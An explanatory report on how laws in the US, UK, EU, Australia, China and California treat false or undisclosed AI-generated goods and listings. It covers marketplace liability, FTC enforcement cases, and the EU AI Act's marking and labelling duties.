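Marketplaces are easy to find and have money, so disappointed buyers and cheated competitors turn to them. But in the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The seller usually provides the listing, so the marketplace usually isn't liable for a lie in it.

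Courts have applied Section 230 to claims about the origin of goods. Amazon's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2025) summarizes a suit against the company by Planet Green Cartridges, which alleged that other sellers' listings falsely described printer cartridges as "remanufactured." The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case and held that Section 230 barred most of the claims. A painter who sued Etsy over other people's "hand-painted" AI prints would probably face the same obstacle.

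Etsy's *Declaratory Judgment Complaint* (2025) gives the company's side of a dispute with the Cashmere and Camel Hair Manufacturers Institute (CCMI), an American trade association that buys garments sold as cashmere and has laboratories test them. CCMI sued in 2022 to make Etsy stop sellers from using the word "cashmere" for goods that were not cashmere. Etsy says the order CCMI wanted would have blocked more than 17,000 sellers. The two sides resolved that case in early 2023, but CCMI renewed its demands in 2025. That December it sent Etsy test results for three garments that contained no cashmere. Etsy removed those listings and every other listing from the same sellers that mentioned cashmere.

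Etsy then asked a court to declare that Section 230 protected it. The company argued that checking every fiber claim across more than 100 million listings would be unworkable, and that CCMI's demands would apply even to a soy candle named after a cashmere sweater.

Etsy acted on CCMI's laboratory results. No test can detect AI in a poster as reliably as a laboratory can detect cashmere in a sweater, so an artist who complains about a fake "hand-painted" print usually has weaker evidence.

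Section 230 doesn't protect what a company itself says or makes. Law professor Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* cites a ruling involving the data company LiveRamp that denied immunity to a defendant that "contributes to or shapes the content at issue." Goldman dislikes that wording, and almost any service could be said to shape what its users post. But Shutterstock's generator produces pictures that Shutterstock sells, so the company would struggle to argue that they are someone else's information. A marketplace whose own software wrote a false product description could have the same problem.

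Massachusetts used a similar distinction against Meta. The state accused the company of designing its service to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about safety. The state's highest court held that Section 230 doesn't bar those claims, in an opinion reproduced in Meta's *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026), filed with the US Supreme Court. On that reasoning, a state attorney general could in principle sue a marketplace for its own false promises about human-made goods. Craft Industry Alliance's *Etsy's AI Problem* includes a warning that platforms could face lawsuits or regulators if people routinely pass off AI work as handmade. In the US, such a case would probably have to rest on the platform's own advertising, because Section 230 covers the sellers' listings.

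British advertising rulings are stricter about a marketplace's ads. In *DBZ Marketplace Online Ltd*, the ASA challenged two Debenhams ads with crossed-out prices for goods from other sellers, including a bed at £349 that the ad compared with £619. Debenhams argued that it operated as a marketplace, but the ASA found both ads misleading. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *ASA rulings on Black Friday price claims just dropped* (2026), treats this as confirmation that marketplaces can't pass responsibility to their sellers. But the ruling concerned ads in Debenhams' own name, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for a listing that nobody promoted.

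EU law falls between these positions. A marketplace has no general duty to look for illegal listings, but it loses its protection if it learns of one and fails to act promptly. A buyer's report that a print is falsely labeled "hand-painted" therefore puts some legal pressure on the marketplace in the EU, while a report in the US generally doesn't. A marketplace can also lose its protection under consumer law if it presents a product so that an average buyer would think the marketplace itself was the seller.

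### What authorities and buyers have pursued

| Case | The objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, US, 2024 | False claims about a legal chatbot | $193,000 |
| Ascend Ecom, US, 2024 | False promises of income from AI-run stores | FTC alleged losses of at least $25 million |
| Rytr, US, 2024 | A tool that could write fake reviews | An order, which the FTC later withdrew |
| Workado, US, 2025 | Overstated accuracy of an AI detector | An order without a payment |
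| Cox Media Group and two partners, US, 2026 | An AI listening service that did not exist | $930,000 |
| Apple, US, 2026 | AI features that were not ready | $250 million settlement |
| WiggyDog, UK | A toy less lifelike than its ad | ASA upheld the complaints |
| Henry's Boots, UK, ads from 2024 | Unproven "handmade" claims, missing address | ASA banned the ads |
| Four "ghost stores," Australia, 2025 | False claims about location, closure and quality | Public warnings |
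| Handbag shop, Spain, 2026 | AI image of a young man in the shop's marketing | Complaint by a consumer group |

No authority in these cases punished a seller merely for not disclosing the use of AI. Apart from Rytr, the American companies had exaggerated or invented what their AI could do, whereas someone who sells an AI-generated picture of a fox as a painting hides the AI. The British and Australian cases concerned false claims about goods or the people selling them.

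### False claims about AI

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced five cases in a sweep called Operation AI Comply. It described the targets as businesses that used "AI hype" or sold AI tools that others could use to deceive (FTC, 2024). One was DoNotPay, which offered a chatbot that could supposedly write "ironclad" legal documents and check small firms' websites for violations. The FTC (2024) said the service fell well short of these claims. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, stop misleading people and notify certain subscribers.

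Ascend Ecom charged aspiring online sellers to open stores on sites such as Amazon and Etsy, promising that AI would help them earn a passive income. PPC Land's *FTC launches Operation AI Comply to combat deceptive AI claims and schemes* reports that the company allegedly cheated them of at least $25 million.

Inside Global Tech's *FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions on Marketing of AI-Enabled Products* (2024) quotes an FTC warning to businesses that using an AI tool to develop a product is not the same as offering customers a product with AI in it. The warning helps buyers who want a product with AI in it and might not get one, but a company that designed a mug with AI without disclosing it would still comply.

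The Workado case is relevant to the use of software to detect undisclosed AI work. The company advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged in 2025 that it was only 53% accurate on general text. State attorneys general have brought similar cases. Texas settled in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a generative AI tool and, according to the state, overstated the tool's accuracy.

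Cox Media Group, an American broadcaster, and two marketing firms sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. They said that AI picked up conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers, worked out who was ready to buy, and showed those people local ads. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that no such technology existed. Customers got email lists that the companies had bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. In May, the FTC (2026) announced settlements totaling $930,000, and it made them final on 26 August. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) puts Cox's share at $880,000, which leaves $50,000 for the two marketing firms.

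Private buyers have obtained far more money. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle *Landsheft v. Apple*, a class action over the marketing of AI features for the iPhone 16, including an improved Siri assistant. According to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), the buyers argued they had paid extra for features that weren't ready. Apple admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the buyers were right.

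Someone who bought a print without being told it was made with AI could make the reverse argument, that she paid extra because she thought a person had made it. But Apple sold the same phone to millions of people, while a print seller may have a few hundred customers who each lost a few dollars, too little to pay for a lawyer.

### Fake reviews and the Rytr reversal

Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned reviews and testimonials that falsely appear to come from a real customer, including AI-written ones. A pattern seller breaks the rule by having a chatbot write five-star reviews or by paying people to praise patterns they have never used. A real customer can still use a chatbot to tidy up her review. The rule doesn't cover "Ethan Neulife," whose publisher presents him as the book's author, not as a reviewer.

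Sellers who knowingly break the rule risk penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 itself, which helps explain some of the modest sums in the other cases. According to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), the agency has sent companies a letter stressing that they must comply with the rule.

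The FTC also brought a case against a software provider, Rytr, whose AI writing service could draft customer reviews. Some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of them. The FTC alleged in 2024 that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people and that the service was unfair. Rytr settled, and the final order of 16 December 2024 banned it from selling any service for generating reviews. About a year later, the FTC set the order aside.

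When the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, it concluded that the company fitted none of three situations in which a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception. A supplier can be liable if it provides the deceptive marketing material itself, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that a particular customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint hadn't alleged that anyone published a false review written with Rytr, and the tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024 and later became chairman, had argued that makers of pencils and printers would be equally liable under the FTC's theory.

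By the time of the second order, the FTC's majority had changed and the White House had told the agency to review orders that unduly burdened AI, but the facts of the case were the same. In the FTC's announcement, its consumer protection director, Christopher Mufarrige, objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner." Politics clearly played a part, but the point about missing evidence is fair. By the same reasoning, the maker of an image generator wouldn't be liable for a fake painting unless it had reason to know what the customer was doing.

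### Shopkeepers who don't exist

Authorities have come closest to addressing undisclosed AI in cases about shops with invented owners. In 2025 Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, issued formal warnings about four websites. The ACCC's *Consumers warned about ghost stores imitating Australian businesses* alleges that they posed as local boutiques with closing-down sales, although their operators were overseas, had no plans to close and shipped poor-quality clothes and shoes. By then the ACCC had received at least 360 reports that year about 60 online retailers. It lists AI-generated pictures of the owners among the signs of a ghost store, along with missing phone numbers and overseas return addresses, but it did not allege that the pictures themselves broke the law.

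The ACCC can issue such a warning if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, believes that people have suffered or are likely to suffer harm, and considers a warning to be in the public interest. Warnings are therefore useful against operators who may never appear in an Australian court. The ACCC also asked Meta and Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, to act against ghost stores. Jeweller's *Business owner takes legal action over ghost store scammers* (2026) reports that Ryan Billington, a 20-year-old business owner, sued Shopify in Australia, alleging that it had refused to remove two ghost stores that copied his website and designs.

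In September 2026, the Spanish consumer group Facua reported a website called francrafts.shop for using an AI-generated image of a young man with Down's syndrome to sell handbags, according to Sur in English's *Spain's consumer watchdog reports website for using AI image of young man* (2026). Facua alleges several violations. If the authorities punish the shop for the image alone, the case would become the clearest exception to the pattern in the table. But the invented shopkeeper also misleads buyers about who is selling the bags, so the case is more like the cookbook by an invented expert than the poster sold without any mention of AI.

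The ASA's ruling on Henry's Boots concerned a Facebook ad and a website, both from November 2024, that told the story of a cobbler closing his workshop after thirty years. They showed him at his bench, and the ad included a made-up newspaper page with the headline "Henry's final farewell." Shoppers could get up to 80% off. The ASA understood that the pictures were AI-generated and that Henry wasn't a real person.

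It treated the pictures as part of the claim that Henry had made the boots by hand in his workshop, not as a breach in themselves. It asked the seller for evidence and got no reply. It also found no evidence that the shop was closing or that the boots carried the promised lifetime guarantee. A bootmaker who made the boots himself could presumably have illustrated his ad with generated pictures.

The ASA upheld one more complaint, this one about an omission. The website gave no address and said only "Company details: on request." The advertising code counts the seller's geographical address as material information in any ad that quotes a price, so the ASA didn't have to consider whether an address would have changed anyone's decision. If the code listed AI use in the same way, the ASA could have upheld a complaint about the undisclosed use of AI in the pictures just as directly, once it had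 established that AI made them.

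## The EU AI Act's marking and labelling duties

Etsy, Amazon and Adobe all rely on sellers to disclose that they used AI, although sellers can lose business by doing so. The EU's AI Act therefore places its broadest duty on the companies that build AI generators, who must mark the output before it reaches any seller.

There is a good case for starting with the companies behind image generators. They have less to gain than sellers from hiding AI, because their customers already know they are using it. Each company can mark every picture by changing one piece of software, while Etsy has to get honest answers from millions of sellers. The largest AI companies also have European revenue and known addresses, so an authority can fine them more easily than a shop that changes its name every few weeks.

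A dishonest seller can choose a generator that doesn't mark its pictures. If most companies mark theirs, people may start to trust unmarked pictures, making the few tools that leave out the marking more attractive to dishonest sellers. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Act covers complete open-source generators but not components such as a bare model that anyone can download. A seller who builds such a model into a generator on her own computer may become responsible for marking its pictures, but authorities are unlikely to find out.

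### What providers must mark

Article 50 of the Act, on transparency, requires providers to mark AI output (paragraph 2) and some deployers to label it (paragraph 4). The rest of the article mostly concerns chatbots and systems that read people's emotions, so it rarely affects goods. The Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their main reference.

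A company that offers an AI system in the EU under its own name counts as a provider, even if another firm developed the system for it or the system is free. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output there, though the Commission makes allowance for use that a provider couldn't foresee. A website that uses another company's model to turn pet photographs into portraits is also a provider. It can rely on the marking the model's maker built in, but it remains responsible if that marking doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

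The marking duty covers text, images, audio and video, whether AI generated them or only manipulated them. Providers also have to give people a way to detect the marking, and the European Commission considers a marking without a detection tool a breach. As far as is technically feasible, the marking and the tool must meet four requirements:

| Requirement | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Effective | People can use the tool to tell the system's output from other content |
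| Reliable | The tool gives the right answer under normal conditions |
| Robust | It still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks |
| Interoperable | It works across different companies' systems |

Providers may take cost into account, and they don't have to adopt techniques that are still experimental.

The marking duty doesn't cover standard editing or changes that leave the substance of a work alone. A provider doesn't have to mark a photograph if its tool only removed dust spots or corrected the colours, but it does if the tool inserted an object that changes what the picture shows. Correcting the grammar of a text is also exempt, but rewriting a passage so that its style, structure and meaning change is not. When an author asks a model to improve a clumsy page, the boundary is as unclear here as it is under Amazon's disclosure rules.

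The European Commission also lists AI translations among the exempt edits, whereas Amazon counts them as AI-generated. A novel that AI translated from Spanish may therefore reach English readers without any marking.

### What sellers must disclose

Paragraph 4 applies to sellers who are deployers, meaning that they use an AI system professionally. Anyone who regularly earns money from a shop, however small, is acting professionally. An American who posts a deep fake on the open internet can also be a deployer, because she can foresee that people in the EU will see it.

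The European Commission defines deployers by their control over the use of AI. A company that lets its advertising agency decide whether to use AI isn't a deployer. By the same logic, neither is a lamp shop that licenses an AI-generated picture from a stock site. The deployer's duty falls on the contributor who generated the picture. Etsy and Adobe Stock aren't deployers when they only carry other people's AI work, although the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve markings and labels.

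Deployers must disclose deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a picture of a woman who doesn't exist can be a deep fake, because someone like her could exist. A picture of a dragon, or of an elephant driving a car, isn't one, because it has no potential to mislead.

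The seller's intentions don't matter, and the test takes account of everyone likely to see the picture, including children and people who know little about AI. The provider's hidden marking doesn't count as the seller's disclosure, because people must be able to notice the label without software.

The duty is lighter if the deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer still has to disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film studio that uses a deep fake of a dead actor can put the notice in the credits. The Commission interprets this exception strictly, and purely commercial pictures don't qualify.

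Paragraph 4 also covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health, consumer safety or the environment. The deployer doesn't have to label the text if a person has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. In the European Commission's view, the reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling isn't enough. Readers must also be able to easily find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

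The Commission's examples of texts that need a label include an AI-generated book on climate change that its author published on an e-commerce site without competent review, and a lifestyle article, partly rewritten by AI, that compares the effects of diets on a disease. The renal cookbook by "Ethan Neulife" would probably need a label too, if AI wrote it after the duty began, and so would an AI-generated guide to edible mushrooms. The publisher could avoid the label by having a dietitian or mycologist check the book and by saying who is responsible for it, which would protect readers better than the label.

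### Dates and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, notes that these systems included most of the chatbots and image generators people used last summer. Newer systems had to mark their output from the day they launched. Sellers got no extra time to label deep fakes.

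The duties don't apply retroactively to images and recordings, so nobody has to mark or label the AI images that were already on Adobe Stock. But an author who generated text on matters of public interest before August 2026 still has to label it if she publishes it afterwards.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. An AI company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million, while an Etsy seller who takes in €40,000 a year risks at most €1,200. The authorities must also consider how serious the breach was, so a first-time seller would probably pay much less, and finding her could easily cost more than the fine.

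The Commission's AI Office supervises providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most others, including sellers. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so an illustrator could report a competitor's unlabelled deep fake to a national authority.

The grace period ended on 2 December 2026. As of 5 December, no authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 50, and an investigation would take far longer than three days. Also on 2 December, Jarovsky reports, the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Authorities will probably take up such cases before they look into unmarked posters.

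### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires markings to be robust but doesn't specify a technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026) supplies the details. Kalina Bontcheva led the group that wrote the part for providers, and Anja Bechmann led the group for deployers. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page of the same title, the AI Office appointed the six experts who drafted the Code, and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments commented on it over three rounds. The final version appeared on 10 June 2026.

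Signing the Code is voluntary. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it, and will ask other companies to show that their own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code step by step. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July, and that the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, endorsed this the next day. If the Code had been judged inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules on everyone.

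Because no single technique meets all four requirements, signatories must normally use two. They attach digitally signed metadata to the file, recording that AI generated or manipulated the content, and hide a watermark in the content itself. This applies to images, audio, video and text in a container such as a PDF or Word file. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and only if it is at least 200 tokens (around 150 English words) long. A typical product title or short listing description is shorter than that.

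The Code also encourages signatories to record which system made the content and when. CEPIC, the picture agencies' trade body, interprets the references to relevant standards as meaning C2PA and related metadata.

**Detection.** Signatories must offer a free tool that checks for their own markings, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Users can download a digitally signed, timestamped result, which could help a buyer in a dispute.

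Each tool looks only for its own company's markings, so someone checking a poster may have to try several, and a negative result from one doesn't rule out another company's markings. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example by running a shared detector or putting a readable signpost in each file that shows which tool to use.

Watermarks in plain text are less reliable, so signatories may limit access to text watermark detectors to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. A reader who wonders whether AI wrote a romance novel may therefore be unable to check it for a watermark.

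Signatories who publish deep fakes must show the letters "AI" on or over the picture, where viewers will notice them without clicking. The EU offers free icons for this, two of which add the word "generated" or "modified." In tests in several member states, people noticed and understood icons with an added word better than those without. An audio deep fake must begin with a short spoken notice if there is no screen. For artistic works, the notice can go beside the image, in the description, or on the packaging.

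### How the drafts changed

According to Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025), the first draft, dated 17 December 2025, already held that no single marking technique was sufficient. It also went further than the final text in some respects. According to Mondaq, providers could fall back on fingerprinting or logging where metadata and watermarks were unreliable, as they often are for text. Fingerprinting stores a condensed description of each output, and logging stores the output itself. Under the draft, companies that make AI models were also expected to mark their models' output.

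Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* presents the second draft of the Code, dated 5 March 2026, as a relaxation. In the final Code, logging and fingerprinting are optional and can't replace the required markings, and Bontcheva and colleagues encourage but don't require model makers to build in watermarks.

A log could have shown that a chatbot produced a passage in a novel even if the author had pasted it into a new file. But the chatbot company would have had to keep copies of what its customers generated, including private letters, and the Code cites privacy and security as reasons for caution. For deployers, by contrast, the drafters turned the March draft's sample icons into finished ones. A task force is to develop an interactive version that details what AI changed.

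### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers. Some, including Getty Images, signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which make many of the tools that sellers use.

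Adobe, Amazon, Etsy, Shutterstock and Midjourney aren't on the list, and neither is the maker of Grok, one of the models behind Coral Hart's romances. The absence of Midjourney and Adobe matters most for pictures. Both must still mark their output by law, but they haven't committed to the Code's two layers. Etsy's absence matters less because the Act places no marking duty on a marketplace that only carries other people's goods, although Etsy would be a provider if it offered sellers its own image generator.

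Most of the well-known deployers are companies such as Lufthansa and Bulgari. A one-person Etsy shop has little reason to sign a code that comes with internal compliance processes, even if those are scaled to its size.

### Five goods under the Act

The table assumes that a professional seller made each item after 2 August 2026, with a tool that already had to mark its output.

| Item | Must the seller label it? | Must the provider mark the file? |
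|---|---|---|
| AI-generated novel | No | Yes |
| AI-generated poster | Only if it could pass for something real, and then lightly | Yes |
| AI-generated crochet pattern | Not the instructions, but pictures of a toy nobody made | Yes |
| Photorealistic AI image of a lamp for sale | Yes, if it could mislead buyers about the lamp | Yes |
| AI-narrated audiobook | Only if listeners would be misled about who is reading | Yes |

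The European Commission gives AI-generated fantasy novels as an example of text that needs no label, because they don't inform the public about matters of public interest. The same is true of romances, so the Act would allow Hart to publish another 200 without telling readers. The text Claude wrote would carry a watermark, though it might not survive Hart's edits. If she generated the cover as well, the image file would carry a marking. A cover that looked like a photograph of a real couple might also need a discreet notice in the book's description.

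Whether the poster is a deep fake depends on its style. A photorealistic fox in the snow resembles a real animal and could pass for a wildlife photograph, so it is probably a deep fake. Because it is also art, a line in the listing description would be enough, and Etsy already requires the disclosure there. A watercolor fox probably isn't a deep fake, since nobody would take it for a record of a real event. A convincing imitation of a hand-painted watercolor could arguably be one, because the Commission counts artworks among the "objects" that a deep fake can resemble and says that authenticity includes how something was created. But the Commission's examples concern people, products and events, and it treats an AI cartoon of a historical scene as harmless.

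The crochet pattern's instructions are neither a deep fake nor a text on a matter of public interest, so Article 50 does not require the seller to disclose the use of AI, though Etsy's rules now ban such a pattern. A generated picture of the finished Highland cow is a deep fake and needs a visible label, because it shows a plausible object and misleads buyers about what the pattern produces. A seller who labels the picture "AI generated" has technically met her Article 50 duty, even if the instructions don't work. Instructions written by a chatbot will carry a watermark if they are at least 200 tokens long. If the chatbot exported the PDF itself, the file should also have signed metadata, but if the seller pasted the text into her own template, only the watermark may remain.

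The European Commission's test is whether a product picture misleads people about the real product, for example by making it look better than it is. The generated picture of the "stained glass" cat lamp that turned out to be airbrushed plastic would need a label. A photograph of a real lamp in a generated living room would not need one if the lamp looks as it does in life. It is less clear whether a fully generated picture that matches the lamp exactly needs a label. It shows the lamp truthfully but looks like a photograph that nobody took, so a cautious seller would label it. The lighter rules for art don't apply, because a product picture is commercial. The "AI" sign has to be on the picture, so a sentence further down the listing would probably not satisfy the Act, even if it satisfied Etsy.

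The Commission generally excludes pictures of lifeforms that biology doesn't recognise from the definition, but only if they have no potential to mislead. Pictures of flowers shaped like cat heads may therefore still be covered, because people bought seeds for them.

The Commission says that copying voices for fictional characters in an audiobook isn't a deep fake if nobody is deceived about the identity of the narrators. A seller who credits a "synthetic voice" therefore has no further duty. If she clones a famous actor's voice and leaves listeners to assume that he read the book, the recording is a deep fake and she must disclose it. Because the book is fiction, she can put the notice in the description or on the CD case. The guidelines don't settle the most common case, a lifelike voice with no narrator named. Many listeners will assume that a person is reading, so a note in the listing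 is the safer choice. In all these cases, the company that supplies the voice must mark the audio.

### The gap between the seller's duty and buyers' complaints

As the table shows, the Act requires much less disclosure than the Authors Guild and many Etsy buyers want. A seller can offer the novel, the watercolor fox and the pattern's instructions without disclosing the use of AI. The Act targets impersonation, disinformation and fraud, and it requires a visible label where a picture or text could lead people to believe something false about the world. It doesn't address a buyer's wish for a book written by a person.

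The marking covers all five goods, but nobody has to show it to the buyer. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency," since a provider can comply in full while a person who receives the picture learns nothing. The European Commission treats "first exposure" to a marking as the moment when someone decides to check it, which a shopper who suspects nothing never does.

A store could check goods for the buyer. Amazon, for example, could compare an author's private answer about AI use with any watermark in the manuscript, if providers gave it access to their text detectors. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to make their detectors available within such platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms may also have to make deep fakes recognisable as part of managing serious risks to the public. Neither measure requires an ordinary marketplace to tell buyers that a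 poster was made with an image generator.

The Commission's reply to much of this is that consumer law continues to apply alongside the Act. A misleading advertisement or false description is unlawful whether or not it carries a label, and whether or not the Act requires one. The false "hand-painted" claim and the useless pattern were unlawful before Article 50 and still are.

Marking makes it easier to challenge a false "hand-painted" claim about a digital file than it was two years ago. A signed result from the provider's own detector would be strong evidence that AI was used. Regulators get unlimited free access to the detectors of the Code's signatories, so they could check a whole shop in an afternoon. A seller could still claim that she painted the image herself and used AI only to sharpen it, because the Code allows but doesn't require detectors to report how much of an image AI changed.

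Consumer law is weaker when the seller says nothing about origin, because a regulator would have to show that the silence was a misleading omission. The European Commission says the use of AI may be an essential characteristic of a service such as a chatbot subscription, in which case the trader must disclose it before the customer signs up. It gives no such example for finished goods such as a novel or a print, whose buyer may never deal with the AI.

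## Labelling laws in China, the United States and elsewhere

China and the EU both require AI companies to mark what their tools produce. The EU lets marketplaces ignore the marking, but China requires platforms to check for it and tell users what they find. China's labelling rules, translated into English in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), took effect on 1 September 2025 and apply to AI companies, platforms and anyone who uploads AI-generated content.

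Companies whose tools generate text, voices, faces and similar content must add a notice that people can perceive, such as a line of text in an article or a conspicuous label on a picture. They must also include metadata in the file showing that AI made it, which company's tool was used, and a reference number. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

The AI company may supply a seller with a picture without the visible notice if its user agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling it and the company keeps a log for at least six months. A clothes shop can therefore lawfully obtain a picture of a dress without the notice, but it must declare the AI use when it uploads the picture. The rules also forbid maliciously deleting, altering or hiding a label, or offering tools for doing so.

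### What a Chinese platform must check

The platform must check the file, then the uploader's declaration, then the content itself. The notice it adds depends on how strong the evidence is.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell users |
|---|---|
| Metadata recording that AI made the content | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
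| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |
| None of these | Nothing |

Suppose a seller lists an AI-generated fox print. If she uploads the original file with its metadata intact, buyers should see a notice that the print is AI-generated. If she uploads a screenshot, which lacks that metadata, and declares that the print is AI-generated, the notice says only that it may be. If she declares nothing, the notice depends on whether the platform's software detects signs of AI generation. The platform must also add its own name and a reference number to the metadata of anything it labels, so that the next platform to receive the file can detect the label.

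China's labelling rules cover services that transmit "online information content," which plausibly includes the pictures and text in a marketplace listing, though the rules don't mention marketplaces. Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) seems to read them that way. Its *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply to a city legislator, lists the labelling rules among the regulator's measures against the misuse of AI in commerce. Much of the reply, however, concerns customers who use AI to fake evidence for refund claims.

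Even where the rules apply, they require labels only for content on the platform, not for a mug printed with an AI-generated design.

### What Chinese regulators have punished

China's labelling rules set no fines of their own and leave penalties to other laws. In November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued warnings and had apps that failed to label AI content removed from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

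A larger campaign followed in February 2026. TechNode (2026) reports penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items for violations that included fabricated stories, impersonated public figures and invented incidents. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) names social and video platforms as the targets. That month RedNote, a social network where people also shop, said it would label undeclared AI posts itself and show them to fewer users, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026).

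In April the regulator acted against the companies that make the tools. Reuters names Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, three services of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists warnings, orders to fix the problem and penalties for the individuals responsible, but gives no amounts. It also says that people in China made more than two billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, so the February removals covered a tiny part of the total.

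Regulators have evidently enforced these rules more than anyone has yet enforced the EU's. But TechNode's examples of unlabelled content are fabrications and impersonations, not product listings, so they are little evidence of whether a shop would get into trouble for an unlabelled picture of a lamp.

### AI hosts and Singles' Day

China has a stricter rule for livestream selling, in which a host shows goods on video and viewers buy them as they watch. Zhang (2026), in *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector*, puts the trade at more than 4.5 trillion yuan a year. Some hosts are now AI-generated figures that can sell all night.

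China's market and internet regulators (市场监管总局、国家网信办) jointly issued *直播电商监督管理办法* (2025), rules for livestream selling that took effect on 1 February 2026. A seller who uses an AI-generated person must tell viewers so throughout the stream, which also informs people who join partway through. The market regulator can fine sellers 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) for violations that are serious or left uncorrected.

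This notice covers only AI-generated people. A human host who holds up an AI-generated picture of a dress falls under a separate article that bans using AI to spread misleading commercial information. Platforms must also keep, for at least three years, a recording of the stream and a snapshot of the product page as it stood when the customer ordered. An Etsy buyer who wants proof of what a crochet listing promised would be safer taking her own screenshot.

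In China, draft rules dated 3 April 2026 would add labelling duties for "digital humans," the simulated figures that retailers use as hosts and customer service agents, as the lawyer 黄 explains in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*. In June the market regulator promised closer supervision of livestream sales and illegal AI-generated advertising, according to 星島日報's *中國加大對直播電商、AI生成式違法廣告監管力* (2026).

Labelling was weak in ordinary listings during Singles' Day, China's biggest shopping festival, which peaks on 11 November. The news site 华龙网's *AI模特“攻占”双十一* (2026) describes AI-generated fashion models throughout the listings, with AI labels so faint they were practically invisible. Generated pictures cost less than a quarter as much as photographs. ChinaTechNews' *AI Product Images Trigger Consumer Backlash During China's Singles' Day Shopping Festival* (2026) reports a survey of 1,334 people in which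 81.5% had noticed more AI-generated seller images than before, and 89% called such images an upgraded version of misleading product photography. One student waited a month for a dress and received a wrinkled garment with a different hemline.

The survey records impressions, and people can't report the AI pictures that fooled them. Still, these shoppers were complaining more than a year after visible labels became compulsory. Either many listings had no label, or the labels were too small to matter. A label would also have shown the student only that AI made the picture, not what the real hem looked like.

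### California's hidden data

California, like the EU, starts with the companies that provide AI generators. Its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later delayed its start to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's transparency duties began to apply. *AB 2713* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, describes the aim as labelling AI content "fake," labelling much real content "real," and displaying both labels online.

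Providers must embed hidden data in images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file. A visible label is optional. The law doesn't cover text, so it doesn't require any marking on a romance novel or crochet instructions written by a chatbot.

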